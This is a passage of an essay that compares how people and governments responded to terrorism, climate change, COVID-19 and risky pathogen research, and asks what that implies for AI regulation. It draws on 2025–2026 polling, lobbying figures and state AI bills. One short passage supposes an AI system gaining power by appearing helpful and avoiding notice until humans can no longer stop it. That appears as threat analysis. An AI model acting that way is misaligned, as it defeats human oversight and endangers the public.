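Gilbert thought terrorism had all four features and global warming had none. He pointed out that people worried more about anthrax, which killed almost nobody in a typical year, than about influenza, which killed 250,000 to 500,000. He added that few people would remember the date if lightning had caused two planes to crash into a New York skyscraper.

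In KSJD's *Why Climate Change Threats Don't Trigger An Immediate Response From Human Brains* (2019), an interviewer objected that climate change was already an imminent threat to some people, such as farmers with ruined crops. Gilbert replied that these were the people who were now up in arms about it, as his theory predicted. This supports his claim about imminence but does not show that intention matters.

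*On the Divergent American Reactions to Terrorism and Climate Change* (Sunstein, 2007) compared the same two dangers. The Iraq War alone had cost the United States more than the country expected to pay under the Kyoto climate treaty. Sunstein thought Americans were roughly weighing costs against benefits. They believed that strong action against terrorism would help them soon and at a reasonable price, but that strong action on the climate would do little for them in the near future.

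Several habits of mind influenced that comparison. People judge a danger to be more likely when they can easily recall an example, as everyone could after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Outrage made them more eager to act. They also paid too little attention to how unlikely an attack was, and cared less about harm in the distant future.

Sunstein expected Americans to support significant climate action only if the cost seemed acceptably low or if new information, perhaps from a striking event, showed that they had much to gain fairly soon. Later events give the first condition some support. Solar power became far cheaper, and in 2022 Congress passed the largest climate law in American history, which relied mainly on subsidies. But Congress repealed much of it three years later, so low costs did not guarantee lasting action.

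Neither of Sunstein's conditions requires an enemy. Terrorism and climate change differ in too many ways for a comparison to show how much intention matters. COVID-19 is a useful third case because it was imminent and sudden, but nobody intended it to cause harm. Many governments still told most of their people to stay at home within weeks of seeing hospitals fill. The year-2000 bug had no aims either, and organisations spent hundreds of billions of dollars on it. An enemy may help provoke a response, but people can respond on a huge scale without one.

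Enemies can also provoke the wrong response. Sunstein (2003) argued in *Terrorism and Probability Neglect* that strong emotions lead people to focus on how bad an outcome would be and neglect how likely it is. Governments may then adopt rules that are unjustified or even make matters worse, and terrorists exploit this by causing fear out of proportion to the harm. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003, although Iraq had not taken part in the September 11 attacks. A government frightened by an AI system could similarly act quickly and forcefully against the wrong target.

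AI may also fail to alarm people as terrorism does, because terrorists usually want publicity, whereas an AI system trying to gain power would usually do better to avoid it. If it seemed helpful until people could no longer stop it, they would face the full difficulty of defending against a strategic threat without the visible enemy that might have alarmed them into acting.

### An agent, a tool or a product

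How people react to AI may depend on what they think it is. Cheng found that Americans compared AI to a tool, a thief, a friend and a god, among other things. People who used human-like metaphors tended to trust AI more, while those who called it a thief trusted it less. So seeing AI as an agent does not make people afraid of it unless they also think it means harm.

A metaphor can also change which remedy people prefer. Cheng described earlier experiments in which people who thought of crime as a virus infecting their city were more likely to favour rehabilitation over punishment than people who thought of it as a beast. People may likewise want to contain or shut down an AI system if they see it as a hostile agent, punish whoever misuses it if they see it as a tool, or regulate the company that sells it if they see it as a product.

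Cheng's data end in August 2024, long before the incidents of 2026. By September 2026, most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). But when Quinnipiac University Poll asked Americans to choose, in *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 52 per cent were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent about autonomous AI agents. These results are compatible because people can fear both and still fear one more.

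The same Quinnipiac University Poll found that 73 per cent were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. If Gilbert is right that people need someone to blame, they may not have to imagine a hostile machine, since they already distrust the people who build AI. The public also seems to have noticed how fast AI is changing. In October, 64 per cent of Americans thought it was developing too fast (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

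People who think of AI as a mere tool might still support useful rules because they distrust AI companies. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 per cent of respondents supported making these companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. But standards designed only to stop criminals from misusing AI might leave out tests of whether a system would obey its own developer. Respondents also didn't have to give anything up when they answered, so these figures are weak evidence of what people would sacrifice for safety.

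### When a danger threatens the state

Kulveit thought AI might get governments' attention because, unlike COVID-19, it could threaten states themselves. In some scenarios, a state could lose control of its territory, its armed forces or its decisions.

A threat with aims of its own could plausibly provoke a faster response than a pandemic. The Independent Panel found that governments had given pandemics much less attention than war and terrorism. Officials have armies and intelligence agencies to deal with threats to the state, and presidents expect to make decisions about them personally. If an AI danger reached those officials, the response might avoid some of the delays of February 2020.

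But a government might see AI as an advantage for most of the time before it becomes a threat. An army that uses AI to plan operations may feel safer each year, even as it becomes more dependent on the system. Kulveit said only that the danger to states might be clear in some scenarios. If officials recognised the danger only after they had lost control, their concern would come too late.

Governments can also see AI as a threat to the state's survival but fear the wrong thing. A government that fears AI systems will escape human control has reason to restrict them. If it is more afraid of a rival with better AI, it has reason to build more powerful systems as fast as it can, which favours an arms race.

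President Trump opposed slowing AI development because he feared China would gain an advantage. But according to Ortutay and Sanders, about eight in ten Americans thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. Trump did discuss joint guardrails with Xi the following month, so concern about a rival does not rule out cooperation with it.

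The nuclear arms race shows that a threat to the state can both provoke a response and defeat it. In October 1962, the Cuban missile crisis brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. Within a year, they set up a direct communications link and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. Yet the number of nuclear weapons in the world grew from roughly 30,000 at the time of the crisis to about 70,000 in the mid-1980s. Fear of an accidental war made the two governments cooperate on some precautions, but each still feared that the other would gain an advantage.

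Even a government that fears an AI catastrophe might race to build advanced AI. Suppose it thinks that falling behind its rival would be a quarter as bad as a catastrophe, and that the rival will race regardless. Joining the race then makes sense unless doing so adds more than about 25 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe. The government might put the total risk at 40 per cent and still race if it thought that joining would add only 5 points.

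Convincing governments that AI is dangerous is therefore not enough to prevent a race. They must also believe that their own systems add a great deal to the danger, or that their rivals will hold back too. An agreement could reassure them about their rivals, because neither side falls behind if both comply. But each side would need a way to check on the other, and it is much easier to find a large data centre than to tell from outside what its computers are doing.

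## Who gains from the source of the danger?

Governments have reasons to build powerful AI, and so do others. Companies sell it, investors have put large sums into it, and many workers rely on it, whereas nobody sells a respiratory virus. Wei Dai left this difference off his list of five, but it was central to Soares's argument that AI would be harder to govern than pandemics.

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why it might matter who gains. A small group whose members each have a lot at stake will usually organise to protect itself, while a large group whose members each have a little at stake usually won't. Suppose a safety rule would cost five companies 1 billion dollars each and save 300 million people 50 dollars each. The public would gain three times what the companies would lose. But each company would have good reason to hire lobbyists,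 and hardly anyone would contact Congress to save 50 dollars.

If profit is the main obstacle, governments should find it fairly easy to restrict a dangerous activity that few people profit from. In 2022, Soares thought gain-of-function research was such an activity and that governments' failure to ban it was a bad sign for AI, though much has changed since then.

### Why some scientists make viruses more dangerous

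Undark's *The Elusive Payoff of Gain-of-Function Research* (2024) describes an experiment that Troy Sutton, an influenza researcher, proposed in 2018. He was studying H7N9, a bird flu virus that experts feared could cause a pandemic if it began to spread steadily between people. H7N9 should not have spread easily among ferrets, which respond to flu much as people do, but it sometimes infected ferrets in neighbouring cages and picked up new mutations on the way. Sutton wanted to put those mutations into H7N9 and test how well the altered virus infected ferrets.

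Health officials could learn from such an experiment which mutations to watch for. The experiment could also produce a virus that spreads between people more easily than the natural one.

Defenders argue that viruses will mutate anyway, so it is better to learn in advance which changes are dangerous and prepare vaccines. They often mention H5N1, another bird flu. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025), it killed an estimated 60 per cent of the people known to have caught it in the early 2000s, compared with about 1.1 per cent for COVID-19 in the United States. Critics reply that an accident could start the pandemic that scientists hoped to prevent. They favour safer work, such as developing vaccines against many strains at once. Neither side can settle the dispute by calculating the risks, because no single database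 records laboratory accidents and some are never reported outside the institution.

Soares's "half-a-dozen researchers" was an exaggeration, but not a huge one. Private companies do about a quarter of American research on human pathogens, though most of that is not gain-of-function research. The scientists who do gain-of-function work have grants and careers at stake, and governments have relied on experts in the same field to judge whether the work is safe. Olson's theory therefore applies to them too, on a small scale.

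### American rules from 2014 to 2026

| Date | What the US government did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2014 | Paused funding for some experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses | The pause affected 18 projects, seven of which later received exemptions |
| 2017 | Replaced the pause with a review of each risky project before funding | Only the health department set up a review process |
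| May 2024 | Announced rules that would send more studies to special review | The rules were due to start on 6 May 2025 |
| 5 May 2025 | President Trump ordered a halt to funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research and a new policy within 120 days | Agencies suspended 40 projects |
| 20 July 2026 | Banned federal funding for seven kinds of experiment | The 2025 suspension continues until the new system is running |

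The figures for the 2014 pause come from a briefing hosted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) reports that Trump's order superseded the 2024 rules a day before they were due to take effect, after universities had prepared for them.

Scientists disagreed about which experiments the early rules covered. In one study at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), researchers gave a bat coronavirus spike proteins, which viruses use to attach to cells, from eight other coronaviruses. The altered virus could infect human cells. The NIH reportedly decided that neither the pause nor the 2017 rules covered the work. Some scientists agreed, because the original virus could already infect human cells. Critics listed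 other failures. According to Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, the federal review panel never examined the Wuhan experiments, and it allowed almost all of the handful of projects it did examine.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is much stricter. It bans federal funding for experiments that could seriously harm society, for example by helping a pathogen spread, making it resistant to vaccines or bringing back an extinct one. A single independent board must review any experiment that might fall under the ban, whereas funding agencies previously arranged their own reviews. Scientists and institutions that break the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls the policy the first explicit prohibition on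 dangerous gain-of-function research.

The policy still has large gaps. According to a footnote, Congress would have to pass a law to stop all such research by American institutions, including privately funded work. Scientists may generally still use computers to design new pathogens, as long as they don't make them. Other countries can ignore the policy, though the United States encourages them to stop such research too.

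Nobody knows how strictly officials will apply the policy. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter controls, said the outcome could be anything from "too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the definitions were broad enough to hinder research on infectious disease. Allen Segal, one of the society's officers, said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the country should invest in safer laboratories and better training instead.

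The 2025 suspensions give some support to that complaint. Huxiu's Chinese-language report *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) notes that about half of the 40 suspended projects concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and can be treated. All 40 were to remain suspended under the new policy. Agencies had until 17 November 2026 to publish detailed guidance, and research institutions have until 16 January 2027 to set up their own review committees.

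### Whether Soares was right

Soares complained in October 2022 that campaigners had achieved approximately nothing, and he was largely right. The pandemic was almost three years old, and the US government was still using its 2017 rules. But less than four years later, it had banned federal funding for the most dangerous experiments, so his claim was too pessimistic as a forecast, at least for the United States. There is still no prospect of the global ban he also wanted.

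The new policy had no industry to resist it, but it still took more than six years from the start of the pandemic, and the White House missed the president's own deadline by over ten months. The tuberculosis projects suggest that the action was also partly misdirected.

The government moved faster in 2014, when it paused funding in October, within months of several accidents in federal laboratories, even though the accidents had killed nobody. An earlier dispute over two studies of H5N1 had made a pause easier. One likely reason for the difference is that everybody knew the 2014 accidents had happened in laboratories, whereas people still disagree about where COVID-19 came from. In December 2024, the majority on a House of Representatives subcommittee concluded that a laboratory or research accident had probably caused the pandemic. The Democratic minority thought a natural origin was also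 plausible.

This supports Fabian Schimpf's objection to Soares that officials disagreed about what the lesson of COVID-19 was, rather than ignoring it. It also suggests that a small AI accident with an obvious cause might change policy more than a disaster whose cause people dispute.

It is less clear that the new policy vindicates the advisers Soares had in mind. The University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reports that the policy arose partly from concern about American-funded studies in Wuhan. Suspicion of one laboratory may have influenced the policy more than years of general argument about catastrophic risk.

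### The preparedness money that Congress dropped

Nobody profits from being unprepared for a pandemic either, and vaccine companies would have gained from more government spending. Yet Congress refused most of the money President Biden sought for pandemic preparedness in 2021. He first proposed 30 billion dollars as part of a large spending package. The Hill's *Critics say Congress falling short on pandemic preparedness* reports that the White House later asked for 15 billion as a down payment on a 65-billion-dollar plan, and that the version of the package before Congress that autumn contained only about 10 billion. Most of that was for general needs such as hiring health workers and replacing old computer systems, and about 3 billion was for laboratories, vaccines and treatments.

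The package then failed in the Senate, and the smaller law that replaced it in 2022 left out preparedness. Congress also removed $15.6 billion of COVID-19 money from a spending bill in March 2022 after Republicans objected, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Congress cuts COVID-19 funds loose from $1.5T spending package*. Congress passed a law on pandemics that December, but it included no major new funding. In Axios' *Congress' pandemic prep effort receives mixed reviews* (2022), Tom Frieden, a former head of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, said he didn't want people to think Congress had finished the job.

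One explanation is that preparedness was competing with other spending in a shrinking package. KFF's *Public Health Infrastructure and Pandemic Preparedness Provisions* (2021) reports that pressure to reduce costs had halved the total from 3.5 trillion to 1.75 trillion dollars. But the 30 billion dollars Biden proposed for preparedness had fallen by two-thirds, a deeper cut than the package as a whole took.

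Ritchie Torres, a Democratic congressman who wanted more money for preparedness, told The Hill that it had less organised support than other causes and was not as "sexy" as climate change. He also suspected Congress of "amnesia". The spending apparently had public support, since 71 per cent of voters backed the $30 billion in a poll for two advocacy groups, reported by Common Dreams (2021). But politicians can safely ignore such support if it does not affect how people vote.

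Pandemic preparedness faces Olson's collective action problem even without an opposing group that profits from the danger. The people it would save in some future pandemic don't know who they are, so they can't organise. At least one serious campaign, Guarding Against Pandemics, worked on their behalf. Gabe Bankman-Fried founded it, and his brother Sam was then a cryptocurrency billionaire and a leading donor to effective altruism. The campaign had money and access to politicians, but not a large body of voters behind it.

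The sums were small compared with the damage. American output fell by very roughly 800 billion dollars in 2020. Spending 30 billion dollars would have paid for itself if it lowered the chance of another such loss by about four percentage points, even without counting lives saved.

### Pandemics that begin in profitable industries

Some people profit from activities that can start pandemics. In 2017, the Chinese Academy of Engineering valued China's wildlife farming at about 520 billion yuan a year, then roughly 75 billion dollars, and estimated that it employed 14 million people. China banned the trade and consumption of wild land animals for food in February 2020, within weeks of the Wuhan lockdown. But the ban spared fur farming, which made up about three-quarters of the industry's value.

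Denmark went further that November, when COVID-19 was spreading among farmed mink and a mutated version had infected people. The government ordered farmers to kill all of the country's mink, about 15 million animals, and then agreed to compensate the industry with up to about 3 billion dollars. It had no legal authority for part of the order, and the scandal helped force an early election. Still, Denmark shut down a profitable source of danger within weeks, partly because it could afford to pay the owners.

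### How much money is at stake in AI

No government could compensate the AI industry in the same way. In early 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest a total of about 650 billion dollars that year, mostly in AI infrastructure. At that rate, they would spend as much as Biden's 30 billion dollars for pandemic preparedness in about 17 days.

The companies spend far less on politics, though still a lot by political standards. In 2025, Meta spent about $26 million lobbying the US federal government across all issues, while OpenAI and Anthropic each spent about $3 million. Much larger sums went into groups set up to influence the 2026 elections.

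| Group | Main donors | Money by February 2026 | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife | 125 million dollars raised, including pledges | Light national rules instead of separate state laws |
| Meta's election groups | Meta | 65 million dollars committed | State politicians friendly to the AI industry |
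| Public First Action | Anthropic, among others | 20 million dollars from Anthropic | Candidates who support AI safeguards |

Public First Action hoped to raise at least 50 million dollars in all. Even with that much, the groups that favour lighter rules would have had almost four times as much. One of Leading the Future's first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill and was running for Congress. Spending against such a candidate can also discourage other politicians from taking up AI safety, even if he wins.

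### What happened to the bills

The companies have often weakened or delayed AI laws, but not always. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required safety plans and a shutdown mechanism for models that cost over $100 million to train. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes and then decided that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because it covered only the largest models.

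A year later, Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed it before it passed, while OpenAI urged the state to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead. New York's governor signed Bores's bill in December 2025, but only after cutting the maximum fine from $30 million to $3 million.

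The industry suffered its worst defeat in Washington in 2025. Republican leaders tried to bar states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, a proposal that many technology companies liked. The Senate removed it from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. But that December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, which gave the companies some of what they had lost in the Senate.

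None of this proves that money decided the outcomes. Newsom might have vetoed SB 1047 without any lobbying, because he worried about driving a valuable industry out of California. But that worry also stems from AI's profits, since a governor who wants jobs and tax revenue has a reason to go easy on AI companies even if they never lobby. The virus itself brought no jobs or tax revenue that a governor could lose by fighting it.

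### When the people who profit ask for limits

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Many AI workers own shares in their companies, so some signatories were probably arguing against their own financial interest. In 2024, just over 100 current and former employees signed a letter in support of SB 1047.

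Their bosses followed in September, when Amodei called for a slowdown and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed him. This suggests that the industry doesn't simply want to rush ahead.

A company can sincerely want a law that slows everyone down and still refuse to slow down alone. Suppose a delay would cost it 2 billion dollars if all its rivals waited too, but 6 billion if they carried on and took its customers. Suppose it values the extra safety at 3 billion if everyone waits, but only 1 billion if it waits alone. The company should support the law, because the safety would be worth more to it than the delay would cost, but keep racing until the law passes, because waiting alone would cost it 6 billion for a benefit worth 1 billion.

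But the leaders risk little by calling for regulation in general terms. In May 2023, Altman told a Senate committee that the government should license the most powerful AI models. In 2024, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, and in 2025 Altman told another committee that requiring companies to get approval before releasing models would be disastrous. Supporting a specific bill that would cost them money, and continuing to support it as it nears a vote, would be better evidence that the leaders are sincere. None of the three bills before Congress in December 2026 had come close to a vote.

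### The charge of regulatory capture

In November, Amodei set out a detailed plan that included a compulsory wait before new models could help to build better ones. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture happens when an industry bends regulation to serve itself. Big companies can afford inspectors and lawyers more easily than small ones, so costly rules may protect them from competition.

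Sacks had made the same accusation against Anthropic in October 2025. Amodei replied that the company had supported exempting smaller firms from SB 53, whose strictest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. He added that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so it had no reason to harm them.

That is a good answer for start-ups, but it is less reassuring for a large company trying to catch up with the leaders. The effect on such a company would depend on the details of the rules. A compulsory wait after each big advance would mostly hold back whoever is ahead, which is hard to explain as self-interest on Anthropic's part. A licence that only a few companies could obtain would be much more suspicious. Sacks's position isn't neutral either, since venture capitalists tend to gain from lighter rules.

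A rule can also be good for both the public and the companies that asked for it. Chemical companies with substitutes to sell stood to gain from the ozone treaty, and it still protected the ozone layer. If Anthropic would benefit from Amodei's plan, that would be a reason to read the plan closely, but not to think that AI is safe.

### A difference of degree, with one exception

People profit from the sources of both pandemic and AI risk, and the difference is mainly one of degree. Fur farmers, virologists and their funders all gain from activities that could start a pandemic, and fur farming was valuable enough for China to exempt it. Companies, investors and governments have far more at stake in AI, which gives them a reason to resist strict rules. But Soares overestimated how much easier it is to respond to a danger without such opposition. Congress dropped better pandemic preparedness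 even though hardly anyone stood to lose from it.

A more fundamental difference is that AI companies can profit from the source of the danger. As COVID-19 spread, airlines, hotels and restaurants lost money and wanted the virus gone, even when they hated the restrictions. A more capable AI system is usually both more dangerous and more profitable, so companies have more reason to continue as the risk grows. But these companies also control the source of the danger, as no one did with the virus. A handful of chief executives could agree to wait 60 days if a law held their rivals to the same terms.

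## Is AI bound to divide people more than COVID-19 did?

A law that held rival companies to the same terms would have to get through a legislature, which is much harder when the parties take opposite sides. Wei Dai expected AI to be more politically divisive than COVID-19. He wrote that the potentially divisive issues in AI seemed to be "a strict superset" of the politically divisive issues in the response to COVID-19, meaning all of the same issues plus others. The four he added were the trade-off between long-term benefits and short-term costs, and the moral standing, values and control of AI systems.

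### Whether a longer list means more division

Wei Dai compared issues that might divide people over AI with issues that had already divided them over COVID-19, so the AI list was almost bound to be longer. A list written in 2019 of everything people might fight about in a pandemic would also have been longer than the list of what they did fight about. For example, many hospitals wrote rules for deciding who would get the last ventilator, but those rules never became a major dispute between American political parties.

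People can also disagree about something without dividing along party lines. Suppose half of all voters support a rule and the two parties are the same size. If half of each party supports it, the gap between the parties is zero. If 90 per cent of one party and 10 per cent of the other support it, the gap is 80 points. The public is equally split in both cases, but in the second case supporters depend on one party winning because they can find few votes in the other.

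The number of possible disputes matters less than how many political parties adopt. If COVID-19 raised six issues, each with an even chance of becoming partisan, we should expect three partisan disputes. If AI raises ten, each with a one-in-five chance, we should expect two. Wei Dai's claim is a reason to expect more division over AI only if AI issues are about as likely to become partisan as COVID-19 issues were.

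AI also probably does not raise every dispute that COVID-19 did. Making an AI system safer does not require vaccinating anyone, and a pause in training would not close schools or churches. But AI does raise the broader questions behind those disputes, such as how far governments may limit freedom for safety and how much to trust experts. Whether the disputes over AI include all those over COVID-19 therefore depends on how broadly one describes them. They would literally include them all if somebody used AI to design a virus and started a pandemic, because the old arguments about vaccines and closures would return along with the new ones.

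For other AI dangers, the absence of some disputes that arose over COVID-19 may matter. Safety tests and waiting periods mostly require something of a few companies, whereas measures against COVID-19 required something of almost everyone, and strangers could tell which side someone was on by their mask.

### How COVID-19 became partisan in the United States

American politicians began to diverge in how they discussed COVID-19 before most Americans had been exposed to the virus. Jon Green and colleagues, writing in *Science Advances* in 2020, analysed tweets by members of Congress and measured how well a computer could tell a member's party from the text. Democrats wrote about the virus more often and emphasised public health and workers, while Republicans emphasised China and businesses. The difference peaked in mid-February.

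The public soon differed too. Lammers and colleagues found that, in the second half of March, conservatives underestimated the growth in cases more than liberals did, even though their guesses for the first three days were higher. The researchers linked this to President Trump, who had emphasized the low number of early cases, but they did not test whether his remarks caused the mistake. By July, according to a Pew poll, 85 per cent of Democrats and 46 per cent of Republicans saw the virus as a major threat to public health.

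People's movements also differed by party. Anton Gollwitzer and colleagues used location data from about 15 million smartphones a day and found 14 per cent less distancing between March and May 2020 in counties that voted for Donald Trump in 2016 than in those that voted for Hillary Clinton. The gap remained after the researchers allowed for income, age, local case numbers and population density, which matters because people in the countryside have less need to change their habits. *The health costs of losing political representation* cites this work and a study in which party was the most important predictor of mask use, even where local rules required masks.

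It is harder to show that partisanship caused deaths. *The evolving roles of US political partisanship and social vulnerability* compared deaths across counties in three periods. The virus first hit cities with many international connections, and these cities mostly vote Democratic. Between October 2020 and February 2021, Republican-leaning counties with loose mask rules had death rates up to three times as high as those in Democratic-leaning counties.

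Wallace, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Schwartz (2023), in *Excess Death Rates for Republican and Democratic Registered Voters*, looked at individuals instead, matching 538,159 deaths in Florida and Ohio between 2018 and 2021 to 2017 voter records. They used the pre-pandemic deaths to estimate how many people in each party would normally have died, then counted the deaths above that estimate.

| Period | Republican deaths above the expected number | Democratic deaths above the expected number | Gap after adjusting for age and state |
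|---|---|---|---|
| March 2020 to March 2021, before all adults could get a vaccine | 19.4 per cent | 18.8 per cent | −0.9 points |
| April to December 2021, after all adults could get one | 25.8 per cent | 18.1 per cent | 7.7 points |

In the later period, excess deaths (deaths above the expected number) were 43 per cent higher among Republicans than among Democrats. For every 1,000 deaths expected in each group, about 1,258 Republicans and 1,181 Democrats died, a difference of 6.5 per cent in total deaths.

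The gap's timing and its larger size in counties with low vaccination rates suggest that vaccines explain much of it. But Wallace and colleagues did not know who had been vaccinated or what people had died of, and their data covered about 83.5 per cent of American deaths. The gap was mainly in Ohio, and it was reversed among people aged 65 to 74. The estimate also depends on the method, since their 2022 working paper, *Excess Death Rates for Republicans and Democrats During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, put the later gap at 10.4 points. Party may also be correlated with other things that affect health. *The political polarization of health outcomes in the USA* notes that ideology was already becoming a better predictor of health in the 2010s.

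The absence of a gap before April 2021 does not necessarily contradict the county study, because the two studies made different comparisons. Wallace and colleagues compared Republicans and Democrats living in the same state. Unlike the county study, their comparison could not detect the effect of a state's loose mask rules if those rules led to more deaths in both parties.

### The same virus in Canada

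Canada faced the same virus and the same arguments over masks, closures and the economy, but its parties did not take opposite sides at first. For a 2020 paper in the *Canadian Journal of Political Science*, Eric Merkley and colleagues studied social media posts by members of parliament, Google searches and a survey of the public. They reported that no member from any party had played down the pandemic by early April. Supporters of the parties also largely agreed on how serious it was and on social distancing.

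The unity did not last. Compulsory vaccination became an issue in the 2021 election, and early in 2022 truck drivers and their supporters blocked the centre of Ottawa for about three weeks to protest against vaccine rules. Several Conservative politicians backed them. Still, the parties had remained united during the months when delay was most dangerous.

In Brazil, by contrast, President Jair Bolsonaro repeatedly dismissed the danger. Lima, Costa and colleagues (2024), in *Presidential election results in 2018-2022 and its association with excess mortality*, found that places where he won a larger share of the vote tended to have higher peaks of excess deaths. This correlation between places has the same weakness as the American county studies. Still, the evidence from the three countries together suggests that what leaders said in the first weeks mattered more than how many divisive issues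 the virus raised, because the issues were much the same everywhere.

### What Americans think about AI

In 2025, party made almost no difference to how worried Americans were about AI. Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025) reports a Pew survey on whether people were more concerned or more excited about AI in everyday life. For *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Eom, Mackey and colleagues asked 2,519 adults in October 2025 how risky AI would be for society. Age mattered more than party, with 57 per cent of people aged 18 to 25 expecting AI to be mostly or very risky, compared with 44 per cent of those aged 65 and over.

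By the autumn of 2026, pollsters were finding a clearer difference. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a poll of 2,140 adults on the speed of development, and *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (YouGov, 2026) covers a poll on how serious the risks are. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Millman, 2026) reports a poll of 2,980 respondents on regulation, and *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Navigator Research, 2026) reports another on the same subject.

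| View | Date of poll | Democrats | Republicans | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI | 2025 | 51% | 50% | Tech Brew |
| AI will be mostly or very risky for society | October 2025 | 49% | 47% | Eom and colleagues |
| AI is developing too quickly | September 2026 | 76% | 54% | Labow |
| The risks of AI are very serious | September 2026 | 53% | 29% | YouGov |
| The government does too little to regulate AI | October 2026 | 86% | 68% | Millman |
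| There should be more regulation of AI | October 2026 | 74% | 61% | Navigator Research |

The partisan gaps over AI in 2026 range from 13 to 24 points, smaller than the 39-point gap over the threat from COVID-19 in July 2020. Most Republicans also want more regulation, so the parties differ mainly in how strongly they support it. Even among people who use AI every day, 73 per cent told the pollsters in Millman's report that the government was doing too little. Wei Dai feared that dangerous AI systems would find human allies, but so far the heaviest users of AI are not defending it against regulation.

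Voters also have no settled preference between the parties on AI. In mid-September, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a small Republican lead on which party would handle AI better. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant Democratic advantage. In Labow's poll, 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 per cent said neither party could do a good job.

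### Whether the gap is growing

The table cannot show how fast the gap has grown, because the pollsters asked different questions in 2025 and 2026. Republicans may be more willing to call AI risky than to call its risks very serious. Pew's question about concern and excitement allows a safer comparison because Pew has repeated it over time. Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be mainly concerned in 2021 and 2023, but the two parties were level by 2025.

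Republicans' and Democrats' views of AI companies have moved further apart. Axios (2026) reported that OpenAI's reputation score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and 12 points higher in May 2026. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) shows that Democrats had also become less confident than Republicans that the government could regulate AI effectively.

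One plausible explanation is that people judge AI partly by who is in power. Republicans were more worried than Democrats while President Biden was in office and regulating AI, but Democrats have become more worried than Republicans under President Trump, who has opposed slowing it down. If this explanation is right, the gap could reverse again after another election.

*Trump and AI* (2026), a September 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters, gives some support to this explanation. Asked whether safety or innovation mattered more in AI, 80 per cent of Democrats and 73 per cent of Republicans chose safety. When asked about Trump's handling of AI policy, 4 per cent of Democrats and 40 per cent of Republicans approved. The gap between the parties grew from 7 points to 36 when the question named the president. But 42 per cent of Republicans were not sure what they thought of his AI policy, although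 77 per cent approved of him overall. Many Republicans apparently had not yet taken a cue from him on AI and could still do so.

Researchers disagree about how much AI has already divided people. In February 2026, RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* concluded that AI had not become a partisan issue, "at least not yet". ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* describes a survey in which people in both parties were about equally likely to want more action on AI, while the gap between the parties on many other issues was 65 to 76 points.

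Sophie Borwein and colleagues were more worried. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) reports that they surveyed about 6,000 people in the United States and Canada and sorted them into four groups by how they expected AI to affect jobs, prices and product quality. People who saw AI as a threat wanted rules to prevent or delay job losses, while optimists preferred to pay for retraining. These beliefs already matched people's politics fairly closely, so the researchers thought politicians could easily exploit them. But the survey was about the economy, and people who disagree about retraining may still agree about the risk of losing control of AI.

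Using AI does not seem to have become a sign of party loyalty in the way that wearing a mask did. *The Politics of AI* reports that 30.1 per cent of Democrats and 25 per cent of Republicans used AI frequently at work in early 2026. Adjusting for education made the gap statistically insignificant. After adjusting for occupation and industry as well, Republicans used AI slightly more.

### What Congress has done

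The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 against blocking state AI laws, but senators were less united than that margin suggests. The House had already passed the ban as part of a huge budget bill, which got through by a single vote. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, first negotiated a shorter ban with Ted Cruz, the ban's main supporter. She then abandoned the deal and joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell in proposing to remove the ban altogether. Cruz voted with them once it was clear that they would win, and only Thom Tillis, another Republican, voted to keep the ban.

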